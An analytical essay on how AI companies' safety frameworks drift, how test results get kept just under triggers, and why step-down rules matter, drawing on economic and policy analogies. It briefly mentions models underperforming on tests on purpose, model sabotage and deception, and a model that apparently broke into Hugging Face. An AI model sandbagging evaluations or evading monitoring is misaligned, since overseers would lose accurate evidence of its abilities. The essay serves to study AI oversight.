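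| AI research, Critical | Does AI research without human help, for example by finding and confirming one way to double computing efficiency | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress five times as fast for several months | Harder to reach |

The cybersecurity change made the framework stricter. OpenAI used the newer wording when it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026. The old phrase "all software projects" would have given the company more room to say that the model fell short of the threshold.

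The research trigger moved far in the other direction. OpenAI could confirm a single efficiency gain fairly soon after a model found it. By the time it could confirm a fivefold speedup that must last for months, it would have crossed the line some time ago. OpenAI meant the superhuman scientist to be the earlier signal, but set no numerical threshold for it.

The 2025 version also protects against drift by using fixed baselines. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and its help with research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. If each generation of models made a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the last one did (an invented figure), the novice would be about five times as likely to succeed after four generations as at the start. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show that whole increase, while comparing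 it with the previous generation would show the same modest increase every time.

OpenAI had reason to revise the 2023 levels, which it had called speculative from the start. Its rules at the time required anyone proposing a change to summarize the evidence for and against it. That summary went to the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership, but OpenAI did not have to publish it, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for each new trigger.

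OpenAI changed its rules before a model crossed the High threshold for biology, but not long before. In April 2025, it said that its models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could. By June, it said its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

### Persuasion and the competitor clause

The 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a separate risk. A model would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and chose to address it through rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Since then, no level of persuasive ability has been enough to block a release under the framework.

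OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. This was a decision about scope, not a finding that persuasive models are less dangerous than OpenAI had thought. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that this does not "get OpenAI off the hook" for a model at the old Critical level. The LessWrong critic agreed with the removal but remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. OpenAI has since given harmful manipulation its own risk tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements.

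Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

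The public announcement would make any loosening easy to see, which is an advantage over quiet reinterpretation. But the clause ties OpenAI's response to what the least careful competitor does, and it measures the added risk against a world in which the rival's model is already available. If rivals became careless in several small steps, OpenAI could follow each time and truthfully report that it had added little risk, much as NASA's engineers compared each damaged O-ring with the last one they had accepted.

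OpenAI is revising the framework again, and this time it has expanded its response. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated that model. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, on every model at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. OpenAI made this change when a model was already at the Critical threshold, so the late timing of a revision is by itself weak evidence of drift.

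### Anthropic's revisions before 2026

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. The policy's first large revision, made that month, changed this threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further evaluation and faster preparation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not need the stronger safeguards. That conclusion may well have been correct, but the revision replaced a requirement for safeguards with a middle tier for further study.

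The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that its latest evaluations had come three days late, and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work. But the revision also raised the standard of proof, requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold rather than just pass a set of tests chosen in advance. Anthropic could not make that case for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards to the model.

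In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, reasoning that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. Two months later, it put its first model under ASL-3. The old promise would have required it to have the tests for ASL-4 defined by then.

The clearest timing problem came on May 14, 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before it was due to apply, eight days before the release of Opus 4. Previously, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to protect its models from were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. The revision extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised.

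Anthropic justified the change by arguing that theft was not the main route to the harms it feared. The biological threat involved many people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they would more likely get one by finding a general way around the filters than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. For AI research, the main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single thief could publish a model's files and give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic also cited no new evidence about insiders, so it could have made the same argument when it first wrote the standard. On all three questions, this change looks more like drift than recalibration.

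### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell short. The February 2026 rewrite removed the sentence, along with the safety levels above ASL-3 and the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research.

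Anthropic cited competition as its reason in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. This argument concerns the consequences of pausing and is not evidence that the models are less dangerous, so the change is drift as defined here, whether or not it was wise.

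The old commitment was also less firm than it sounded. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, even the first version of the policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them.

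Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic cannot yet match them. The policy does not require a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider delaying.

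The lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, matters most for evidence of misalignment. Anthropic removed it two weeks after reporting that it was difficult to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and so dropped the duty to show that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels. Anthropic replaced it with a threshold for systems with enough access and ability to make serious sabotage plausible. The new threshold is probably easier to reach, but it carries a lighter duty. Anthropic has to describe the model's abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. A company could meet this duty by accurately describing a risk that the old rule would not have allowed.

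### Rewording in 2026

Anthropic has kept changing the remaining research threshold. Version 3.1 requires a doubling of the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities, which is more demanding than it may sound. If a measure called effective scale normally grows by a factor of 9 each year, doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, for a factor of 81.

Since version 3.4, in July 2026, overall progress must also be accelerating. Suppose AI makes research two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but other causes, such as a chip shortage, have cut the underlying rate to 40% of its earlier level. The two effects cancel out, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed on these grounds. It explains that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady rate would not indicate. A separate condition still covers models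 that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive price.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new version includes weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which lowers the bar, but the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists from design to use, which raises it. Anthropic said the revision tracks the real threat better. A few weeks later, it judged, with uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold. Anthropic could answer any suspicion about the timing by publishing its judgment of that model under both wordings.

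### Honesty or retreat

Williams and Freund at first thought the February rewrite made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause causes a scandal, while publishing a worrying report and carrying on may not. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Some critics have lost trust in Anthropic because it had let people believe the promise was binding.

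They nevertheless came to a more favorable view. They argue that if Anthropic was never going to pause alone, it is better to say so than to keep the promise and later use the exception. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. By their account, Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the move away from an implied pause its biggest change. He defends the change partly on grounds of feasibility, saying that ASL-3 took a great deal of effort and that security against the most capable states is not currently possible.

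This is new evidence, but it is about how difficult safeguards are and what a halt would lose. In the example at the start of this section, if halting lost 200 units because a careless rival would take over, the right trigger would rise from 10% to 20% even though the danger had not changed. A company can defend a higher trigger on that basis, but it should say plainly that it is asking the public to accept more risk than before, and let people dispute its estimate of the loss. Anthropic came close to doing this in February 2026, and it must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

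The case for candor applies less easily to the effects on safety. A promise can make a company hesitate even if the company would probably break it, and nobody can now find out whether Anthropic would have kept this one.

### Judgments that shift under fixed wording

The people who apply a threshold can also change its meaning without editing it, because they have to decide what counts as "significant" help or "sufficient" safeguards. David Levari and colleagues (2018) studied this kind of shift in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* by showing people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asking whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the experimenters warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or paid them to be consistent.

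Levari and colleagues found the same pattern with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people started to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rare, they started to reject proposals they would previously have allowed.

AI companies are more likely to face the opposite situation, in which worrying results become more common as models become more capable. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people stopped identifying some borderline dots as blue that they would have identified as blue before. A safety panel that reacted the same way would begin to pass over borderline cases of deception because it had seen so many clearer ones.

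This is only suggestive evidence about expert panels. The experiment that tested an increase used colored dots, not ethical judgments, and its subjects made hundreds of quick decisions alone. A panel reviews a few models a year, has days to discuss each one, and can look up what it decided last time. The shift also mainly affects borderline cases, so a panel should still recognize blatant ones. But much of the evidence about misalignment is borderline, and OpenAI's Research Categories have no numerical trigger that would hold a panel to its earlier standard.

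A company could check for such a shift by mixing old cases, with the names and dates removed, into the new ones its panel reviews. If the panel rates the old cases less serious than it did the first time, and nobody has learned anything reassuring about them since, its standard has drifted.

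## Results kept just under a trigger

A company can leave its thresholds and standards unchanged and still avoid a higher tier by keeping its test results below the trigger. It may do this by making the model less dangerous, which is the purpose of the rule. For example, if the company removes papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, the model may score lower on a biology test because it knows less about viruses.

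A company can also lower a model's test score without reducing the danger. For example, it could train the model to refuse the kinds of questions that appear in the test. The score would fall, but a user who got around the refusals would receive as much help as before. The company could also leave the model unchanged and choose or interpret its tests to get a low result, perhaps by giving the model too little time or discarding a high-scoring run as faulty. Models themselves may also perform below their real ability on a test.

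A single score cannot show which of these happened, so evaluators need a second measurement that the company was not aiming at. If the model lacks the knowledge, it should also do badly when it is given new questions or when its refusals have been trained away.

### Bunching

When many people or firms face the same threshold, avoidance appears in statistics as an excess of cases just under it, usually with a shortage just above. Economists call this bunching. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes kinks, where a rate changes (as at the start of a higher tax band), from notches, where a whole new burden applies at once. Triggers in AI frameworks are mostly notches, because a model that barely crosses one becomes subject to all the requirements of the next tier.

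To measure bunching, economists count the cases in narrow bands on either side of the threshold. They fit a smooth curve to the bands farther away and use it to estimate how many cases would fall near the threshold if nobody were avoiding it. If the curve predicts 100 firms in a band and there are 160, the excess is 60. Careful economists also check that the excess was absent before the rule existed and that it doesn't appear at round numbers where no rule applies.

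### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how much firms would give up to avoid these duties.

In many countries, the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The French line has a break. Firms begin to cluster at about 46 employees, and their number drops sharply between 49 and 50. The line resumes at about 59 employees, but at a lower level. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% remained at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

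Garicano and colleagues estimated from this pattern that the duties burden a firm as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, offer another explanation. Employers declare the headcount on their tax forms themselves and face no tax penalty for a wrong figure, but errors in payroll records can bring heavy fines. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated the same headcount from payroll records, the spike at 49 disappeared.

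The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had jumped from about 50% to about 70% at the 50-employee threshold. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, and firms with 51 became more likely to leave out exactly two, which let them declare 49. Underreporting also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees had a works council or tried to elect one the next year, compared with 60% of those that declared just over 50.

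Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because employers who lie to the authorities risk fines and prison. They also found a jump in headcounts from payroll data, though it was less clear. But random errors would not produce omissions of exactly the size needed to stay below the threshold, so Askenazy and colleagues have the better explanation of the spike. If they are right, many firms grew past 50 employees without reporting it. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP is then probably too high, because it assumes that firms either stayed small or took on the duties.

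### American banks below $10 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 set two size thresholds for banks. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run annual stress tests and accept a cap on their debit-card fees, and those above $50 billion faced further rules on capital and liquidity. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, found that banks bunched just below both thresholds. They found no bunching before the Act, and none at $20 billion or $40 billion.

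By one estimate, crossing the first threshold reduced a bank's annual profits by 0.41%, and crossing the second reduced them by a further 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the combined loss was about $4.2 million a year, equal to the salaries of 52 compliance officers.

Such a small burden can cause bunching because a bank loses very little by staying slightly smaller. By their estimates, a bank that would otherwise have grown to about $11 billion does equally well by stopping at $10 billion. One that would have grown to $30 billion would lose far more by stopping there, so it accepts the duties. The bunching shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018.

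Banks seem to change their actual size as well as what they report. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes an earlier reform that lightened the Community Reinvestment Act's burden on banks with less than $250 million. After the reform, banks just below that line grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly. A smaller bank may do less damage if it fails, so some of this avoidance serves the purpose of the rules.

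Alvero and colleagues also found that banks usually estimated the burden to be much larger than their behavior implied. AI companies likewise have an interest in exaggerating the burden of safety rules, so their behavior near a threshold could be a useful check on what they tell legislators.

### Chips built to fit export limits

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing performance and its interconnect speed (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Export Compliance Daily reported that Nvidia then developed the A800 and H800 to comply with the controls. These chips were versions of its A100 and H100 with slower interconnects.

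This was legal because Nvidia had lowered the measured quantity, but the bureau concluded that such chips could still "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

The bureau rewrote the rule a year later, replacing interconnect speed with performance density, which is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimeters. The new rule restricted any data-center chip that scored at least 4,800 for performance, and any that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A 400-square-millimeter chip that scored 2,400 had a density of 6, so the rule restricted it even though its performance was half the 4,800 limit.

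The bureau said the density limit was "designed to preempt future workarounds". Without it, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip by combining several weaker ones. A manufacturer could not avoid the limits by putting several small chips on one circuit board, because the rule adds up their performance. Exporters also had to notify the government before selling China certain chips that fell just below the limits. This created a middle tier where bunching was likely, so officials would at least see the chips that companies designed to fit under the limits.

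Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed under the new performance limits but had fast memory, which made it well suited to running already trained models. In April 2025, the U.S. government began requiring a license for that chip too.

In January 2026, the bureau agreed to consider sales of much stronger chips to China case by case. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets a performance limit of 21,000, more than four times the old one, and a limit on memory speed. But it applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer cannot design a new chip to fit the limits. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample it picks from each shipment.

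Chips are an easy case for a regulator because their speed is easy to measure. Even so, the bureau took a year to respond to the A800, and Nvidia then found another combination of features that fit the revised rules. Dangerous abilities in AI models are much harder to measure, so a company that wants to keep its test results just under a trigger will probably have more room to do so.

### Limits on training compute

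Some AI laws use the computation used to train a model as a rough sign of its abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

It is too early to tell whether developers are bunching below these limits, and bunching would be hard to detect with the usual method. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms in a typical year, and Alvero and colleagues had about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks. Far fewer AI models come near either limit, and many developers keep their training compute secret.

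Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but their errors would hide any bunching just under a trigger. In a simulation, Garicano and colleagues found that bunching in firm sizes became almost impossible to see when the typical error in a firm's size was a factor of about 1.6. An outside estimate of training compute can easily be wrong by more than that.

The bank study suggests that a smaller developer planning to go just over the limit has more reason to stay under it than a leading developer planning to use ten times the limit. The leading developer would give up too much, as a $30 billion bank would. The smaller one can make up some of the lost ability by training its model on a stronger model's answers, or by letting the model compute for longer on each question. Developers do both for ordinary commercial reasons, so a model just under the limit is weak evidence of avoidance.

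Both laws address some of this. SB 53 counts the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can apply the rules for models above the limit to a model below it if their abilities are equivalent.

### The incentive not to declare a crossing

Under AI companies' own frameworks, each company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold that would impose duties on it. Karnofsky says this distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought this would badly damage the company and do little visible good for the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked those abilities and that the safeguards were on track,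 although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

Anthropic gave this incentive as one of its reasons for the rewrite, according to Williams and Freund. They add that the exception in the old policy would have created a similar problem. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if that was false.

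Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 100 units if it reports crossing a threshold and has to pause, and 300 if outsiders catch it hiding the crossing. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, hiding has an expected loss of 60, which is less than the 100 from reporting, so the company has reason to hide the crossing. A rule-maker can change this by reducing the loss from reporting to below 60, or by raising the chance of detection above one third.

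Anthropic chose lighter obligations, and Karnofsky argues that this lets the company be more honest in its new Risk Reports, because no conclusion in them automatically forces it to stop. That is plausible, but it also means the company has to do less when a report honestly finds serious danger.

A critic can reply that the problem is self-assessment, so the duties can stay strict. The evidence from French firms supports this view. The firms all faced the same duties, but the spike at 49 appeared only in the figure that nobody checked, not in the one backed by fines. Lighter duties also leave self-assessment in place. Williams and Freund note that outside review of the Risk Reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances, and that Anthropic is otherwise "grading its own homework".

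The critic is right about false declarations, but an independent assessor would not remove the incentive to stay under the line. Regulators examine banks' accounts and laboratories can test chips, yet banks and Nvidia still aimed to stay just below the limit. If a company cannot misreport its result, it has to change the model. A strict duty then pushes the company to make the model safer if the test closely tracks the danger, but with a poor test it encourages the company to change only what is measured, as Nvidia did with the A800 chip.

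It is hard to say how much the incentive has affected real decisions. Karnofsky's account supports a change he wanted, although he also admits something unflattering about his employer. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI placed its GPT-6 Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity, when each company could meet the duties and still release the model. We would expect this if the incentive argument were right, but also if no model had yet reached a threshold whose duties the company could not meet.

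### Choosing among test results

A company can get a misleading result without anyone lying. Suppose a framework's limit is 50 points and a model's true score is 52, so the model belongs in the higher tier. The test has a standard error of 4 points, so about two thirds of results fall within 4 points of the true score. A single test will come out below the limit 31% of the time. If the company runs the test three times and uses the lowest result, that result will be below the limit 67% of the time.

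Few companies would openly report only their lowest result, but the chance is the same 67% if a team accepts any result below the limit and retests after any result above it, up to three tests in all. The team may have a good reason for each retest, such as a software fault or a badly worded question. The process is still biased because the team doesn't search as hard for faults in a result it welcomes.

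The table shows how the choice affects this model and another whose true score is 48, which should stay in the lower tier.

| Result the company uses | Chance that the model at 52 comes out below the limit | Chance that the model at 48 comes out above it |
|---|---|---|
| A single test | 31% | 31% |
| Lowest of three | 67% | 3% |
| Average of three | 19% | 19% |
| Highest of three | 3% | 67% |

Using the highest result makes sense if tests mostly understate what a model can do, as OpenAI assumes when it treats the result of each attempt to draw out an ability as a lower bound. It will also put many harmless models in the higher tier. Averaging the three results reduces both kinds of mistake if the tests' errors are independent. If every test understates the model's ability by 5 points, the average will too.

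A company can prevent most of this selection by deciding in advance how many tests to run, how to combine them and what would justify discarding one. If it then publishes every result, including the discarded ones, readers can see whether it discarded mainly high scores.

It could also require a result to be clearly below the limit. With a single test, it might keep a model in the lower tier only if the score is below 43.4. A model whose true score is exactly at the limit would then stay in that tier only 5% of the time, but a safer model with a true score of 45 would also fail to qualify about two thirds of the time. If the company averaged 16 independent tests, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the cutoff could rise to 48.4. The model at 45 would then almost always qualify, so a company with a safe model would gain by testing it more thoroughly.

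## No rule for stepping down

If a company expects that a model will never leave a higher tier once it enters, it has a further reason to keep results just under that tier's trigger. A step-down rule, which states when a model or finding returns to a lower tier, weakens that reason. Without such a rule, a middle tier encourages deferral in two ways.

First, old cases pile up and make the label less informative. Suppose a tier holds 20 models and two of them are dangerous, so a model in the tier has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If the company cleared 15 of the safe models, two of the remaining five would be dangerous, and a 40% chance is a much better reason to act.

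Second, the company hesitates to put a model in the tier at all. Suppose extra safeguards cost 1 unit a month and, if the danger is real, save 100 units more than they cost. If the company can remove them after three months when the danger proves false, a false alarm costs 3 units, and the company should add the safeguards once the chance of danger passes about 3%. If the safeguards will stay for two years whatever the company learns, a false alarm costs 24 units, and the threshold rises to about 19%. In that case, at a 10% chance of danger, the company would rather keep studying the model than add them.

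### Why a level is easier to raise than to lower

A company can meet the condition "we cannot rule out the danger" by knowing too little. To move a model out of the tier, it has to rule the danger out. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a model sabotages fewer than one task in 1,000. A model that has completed only 100 test tasks enters the tier even if it sabotaged none of them, because its true sabotage rate could still be as high as 3%. To leave, it has to complete about 3,000 tasks without any sabotage, or about 4,700 if it commits sabotage once. Those results count for little if the model can tell that it is being tested.

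Waiting does not supply the missing evidence. If nobody uses the model to make a weapon, the reason may be that the safeguards worked.

The person who lowers the level also takes a personal risk. In the first section's example, safeguards were worth having only while the chance of danger was above 1%, so at 0.5% the company should remove them. But needless safeguards rarely cause a scandal, and an official who loses nothing by keeping them, and will be blamed if harm follows their removal, has reason to keep them at 0.5% and even at 0.05%.

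### The color-coded terrorism alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the US government introduced a public alert with five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It began at yellow, the middle level. According to the Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*, the alert never fell to blue or green before the government replaced it in 2011.

Officials could lower the level from orange. The Department of Homeland Security's chronology lists eight increases and eight reductions, and the five nationwide moves to orange lasted 10 to 30 days each. Four of those five responded to threats partly tied to a date, and officials returned to yellow after the anniversary of September 11, the end of the Hajj, Memorial Day and the winter holidays. Of two narrower alerts, one for financial firms in three areas lasted 101 days and one for mass transit lasted 36.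 Officials ended both once long-term protections were in place, and those protections remained after the level was lowered.

In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot against airliners, the Department of Homeland Security raised the alert level to red for flights from Britain and to orange for all other commercial flights. It described the wider alert as a precaution "against any remaining threats out there", but it is hard to show that no threats remain. The department lowered the level for British flights to orange after three days. Its *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) shows that commercial flights were still at orange in November 2010, more than four years later.

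The higher level also lost some of its effect. The Transparency Policy Project describes a 2004 survey by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies reported that moving from yellow to orange changed little because they kept security high all the time.

In 2009, the task force that the government had asked to review the Homeland Security Advisory System concluded that the alert level "more easily moves up than comes down". It proposed making "guarded", the old blue level, the new baseline. Any higher alert would return to it within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified an extension. William Webster, the task force's co-chair, said the burden should fall on those who wanted to keep an alert raised, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*.

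The threat of terrorism may have been above normal for all nine years. If so, yellow was accurate but gave the public no new reason to act. Half of the task force still wanted to keep the colors, and its members agreed that governments and companies had used the levels well in planning their security.

### Alerts that expire

The replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, gives every alert an expected expiry date. The Secretary of Homeland Security can extend an alert or end it early, as Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains. The system began with two kinds of alert, both requiring a credible threat.

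The Department of Homeland Security issued no alerts in the advisory system's first four years. Its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* explained that no threat had met the standard. In December 2015, the department added a weaker notice, the bulletin, for general trends that did not justify an alert. This created a new middle tier, though bulletins, like alerts, had an expiry date.

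At first, expiry dates had little effect because officials kept renewing the bulletins. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* page lists nine general bulletins between December 2015 and January 2020. Each of the eight renewals took effect on the day the previous bulletin expired or the day after. The summaries of both 2016 renewals stated that the basic assessment had not changed. The last five bulletins shared a summary describing "a generational fight against terrorists", which officials were unlikely to expect to end within six months. Two further bulletins, about Iran, extended the unbroken run to March 2020, a total of four years and three months.

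The bulletins then lapsed until January 2021. The Virginia Fusion Center (2023), a state office that shares intelligence with local agencies, counted eight more by May 2023. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025), the last of these expired in November 2023, and the department issued no other for almost 19 months, until the United States attacked Iran in June 2025.

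This is a better record than the aviation alert's. Officials could let a bulletin expire, so nobody had to announce that the danger had passed. But the absence of a bulletin is hard to interpret. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, no new bulletin followed in the first two days. A critic complained about this in HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), which also noted that nobody had been managing the alert website since a lapse in federal funding. The public could not tell whether officials thought the threat was low or had been unable to post a warning.

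### Withdrawing a designation from an AI model

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might later remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4, but it did not specify what evidence would justify doing so. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and gives no condition for removing them. It can still change particular safeguards, but it must report any noteworthy change, usually in its next Risk Report, and should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

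OpenAI's 2025 framework lists what its Safety Advisory Group can do with a model's test results. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include withdrawing an earlier finding. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but a rival's carelessness is not evidence that OpenAI's own model is less dangerous than the company had thought.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It could use this review to reconsider each model's tier. But it considers an update unnecessary if a model is "similarly safe or safer", so evidence that a model is safer does not require any revision.

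Google DeepMind has had fewer chances to use a step-down rule, because none of its three cybersecurity alerts led to a critical designation that it could withdraw.

None of the three companies appears to have publicly withdrawn a designation from a released model. They can usually avoid deciding whether to do so because they designate each model separately, and a later, weaker model can start in a lower tier. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under its ASL-2 standard, although its larger models were already under ASL-3.

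Classifying each new model afresh keeps harmless models from inheriting a label they do not need, but it helps little at the frontier. Each new flagship model is usually more capable than the last, so any doubt about the old one applies to the new one too. A fresh start can also hide a finding about misalignment. If a training method made one model deceptive, a smaller model trained the same way may also be deceptive, and its lower biology test scores would not reveal that.

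OpenAI presumes that if a model is below the High threshold, smaller models distilled from it (trained on its answers) ordinarily need no additional safety measures. It does not state a presumption that models distilled from a High model start at High. For misalignment, a company could presume this until tests of the smaller model gave it reason not to.

### Separate lines for going up and coming down

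A thermostat that switched the heating on and off at exactly 20°C would keep switching as the temperature wavered. Most thermostats therefore switch it on a little below the target and off a little above it, which engineers call hysteresis. A company can do the same with tiers. For example, it could move a model up a tier when a report puts the risk at 20% or more, and move it down only after two successive reports below 10%.

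| Report | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 18% | 22% | 19% | 21% | 14% | 9% | 11% | 8% | 7% |
| Tier with a single line at 20% | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Tier with separate lines | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |

With a single line, the model changes tier four times, although the first four estimates barely differ. Staff would have to remove and restore safeguards, and would soon stop taking the changes seriously. With separate lines, the model goes up once and comes down once. The sixth report is below 10%, but the seventh is not, so the count starts again.

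The second report matters because estimates contain errors. Suppose the true risk is 20% and the reports scatter around it with a standard error of 5 points. Half will fall above a single line at 20% and half below. If their errors are independent, the chance that two given reports both come out below 10% is only about 1 in 2,000.

The drawback is that models stay in the higher tier longer. With quarterly reports, the model in the table spends 21 months there instead of six. A model whose risk has settled between the lines stays much longer. If its risk is really 12%, about a third of the reports will come out below 10%, and the company will need about 11 reports on average to get two of those in a row. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the wait at that pace would be roughly three to six years.

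With separate lines, equally risky models can also end up in different tiers. A model at 12% stays in the higher tier if it was once at 22%, while another at 12% that never reached 20% stays in the lower tier. The company can reduce both problems by measuring more precisely. If the standard error fell to 2 points, the company could raise the lower line from 10% to 16% and keep the same protection against a false step down from 20%.

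A wide gap is easier to accept when the response is modest. Anthropic says its ASL-3 filters add moderate computing costs and occasionally block legitimate requests. Those drawbacks are tolerable for an extra year of caution. Halting training for an extra year is a far greater loss, and a company that foresees it will be reluctant to halt in the first place.

### Pressure to relax

The opposing view is that AI companies already have enough reason to step down. A government department gains little by lowering an alert, but a company that steps down saves money and can sell a less restricted product. If stepping down were easy, product managers would use every report to argue that the danger had passed. That can lead a company to dismiss a risk too early, as NASA did when it listed the O-ring problem as closed before anyone had solved it. On this view, Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve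 its protections is better than any step-down rule because it leaves little to negotiate.

This argument is good when the safeguards impose little burden. It is weaker for burdensome responses, because the company can avoid a permanent duty by never declaring that a model has met the trigger, or by rewriting the trigger afterwards. A demanding step-down rule, written before anyone wants to use it, gives the safety team something to cite when others press for an exception.

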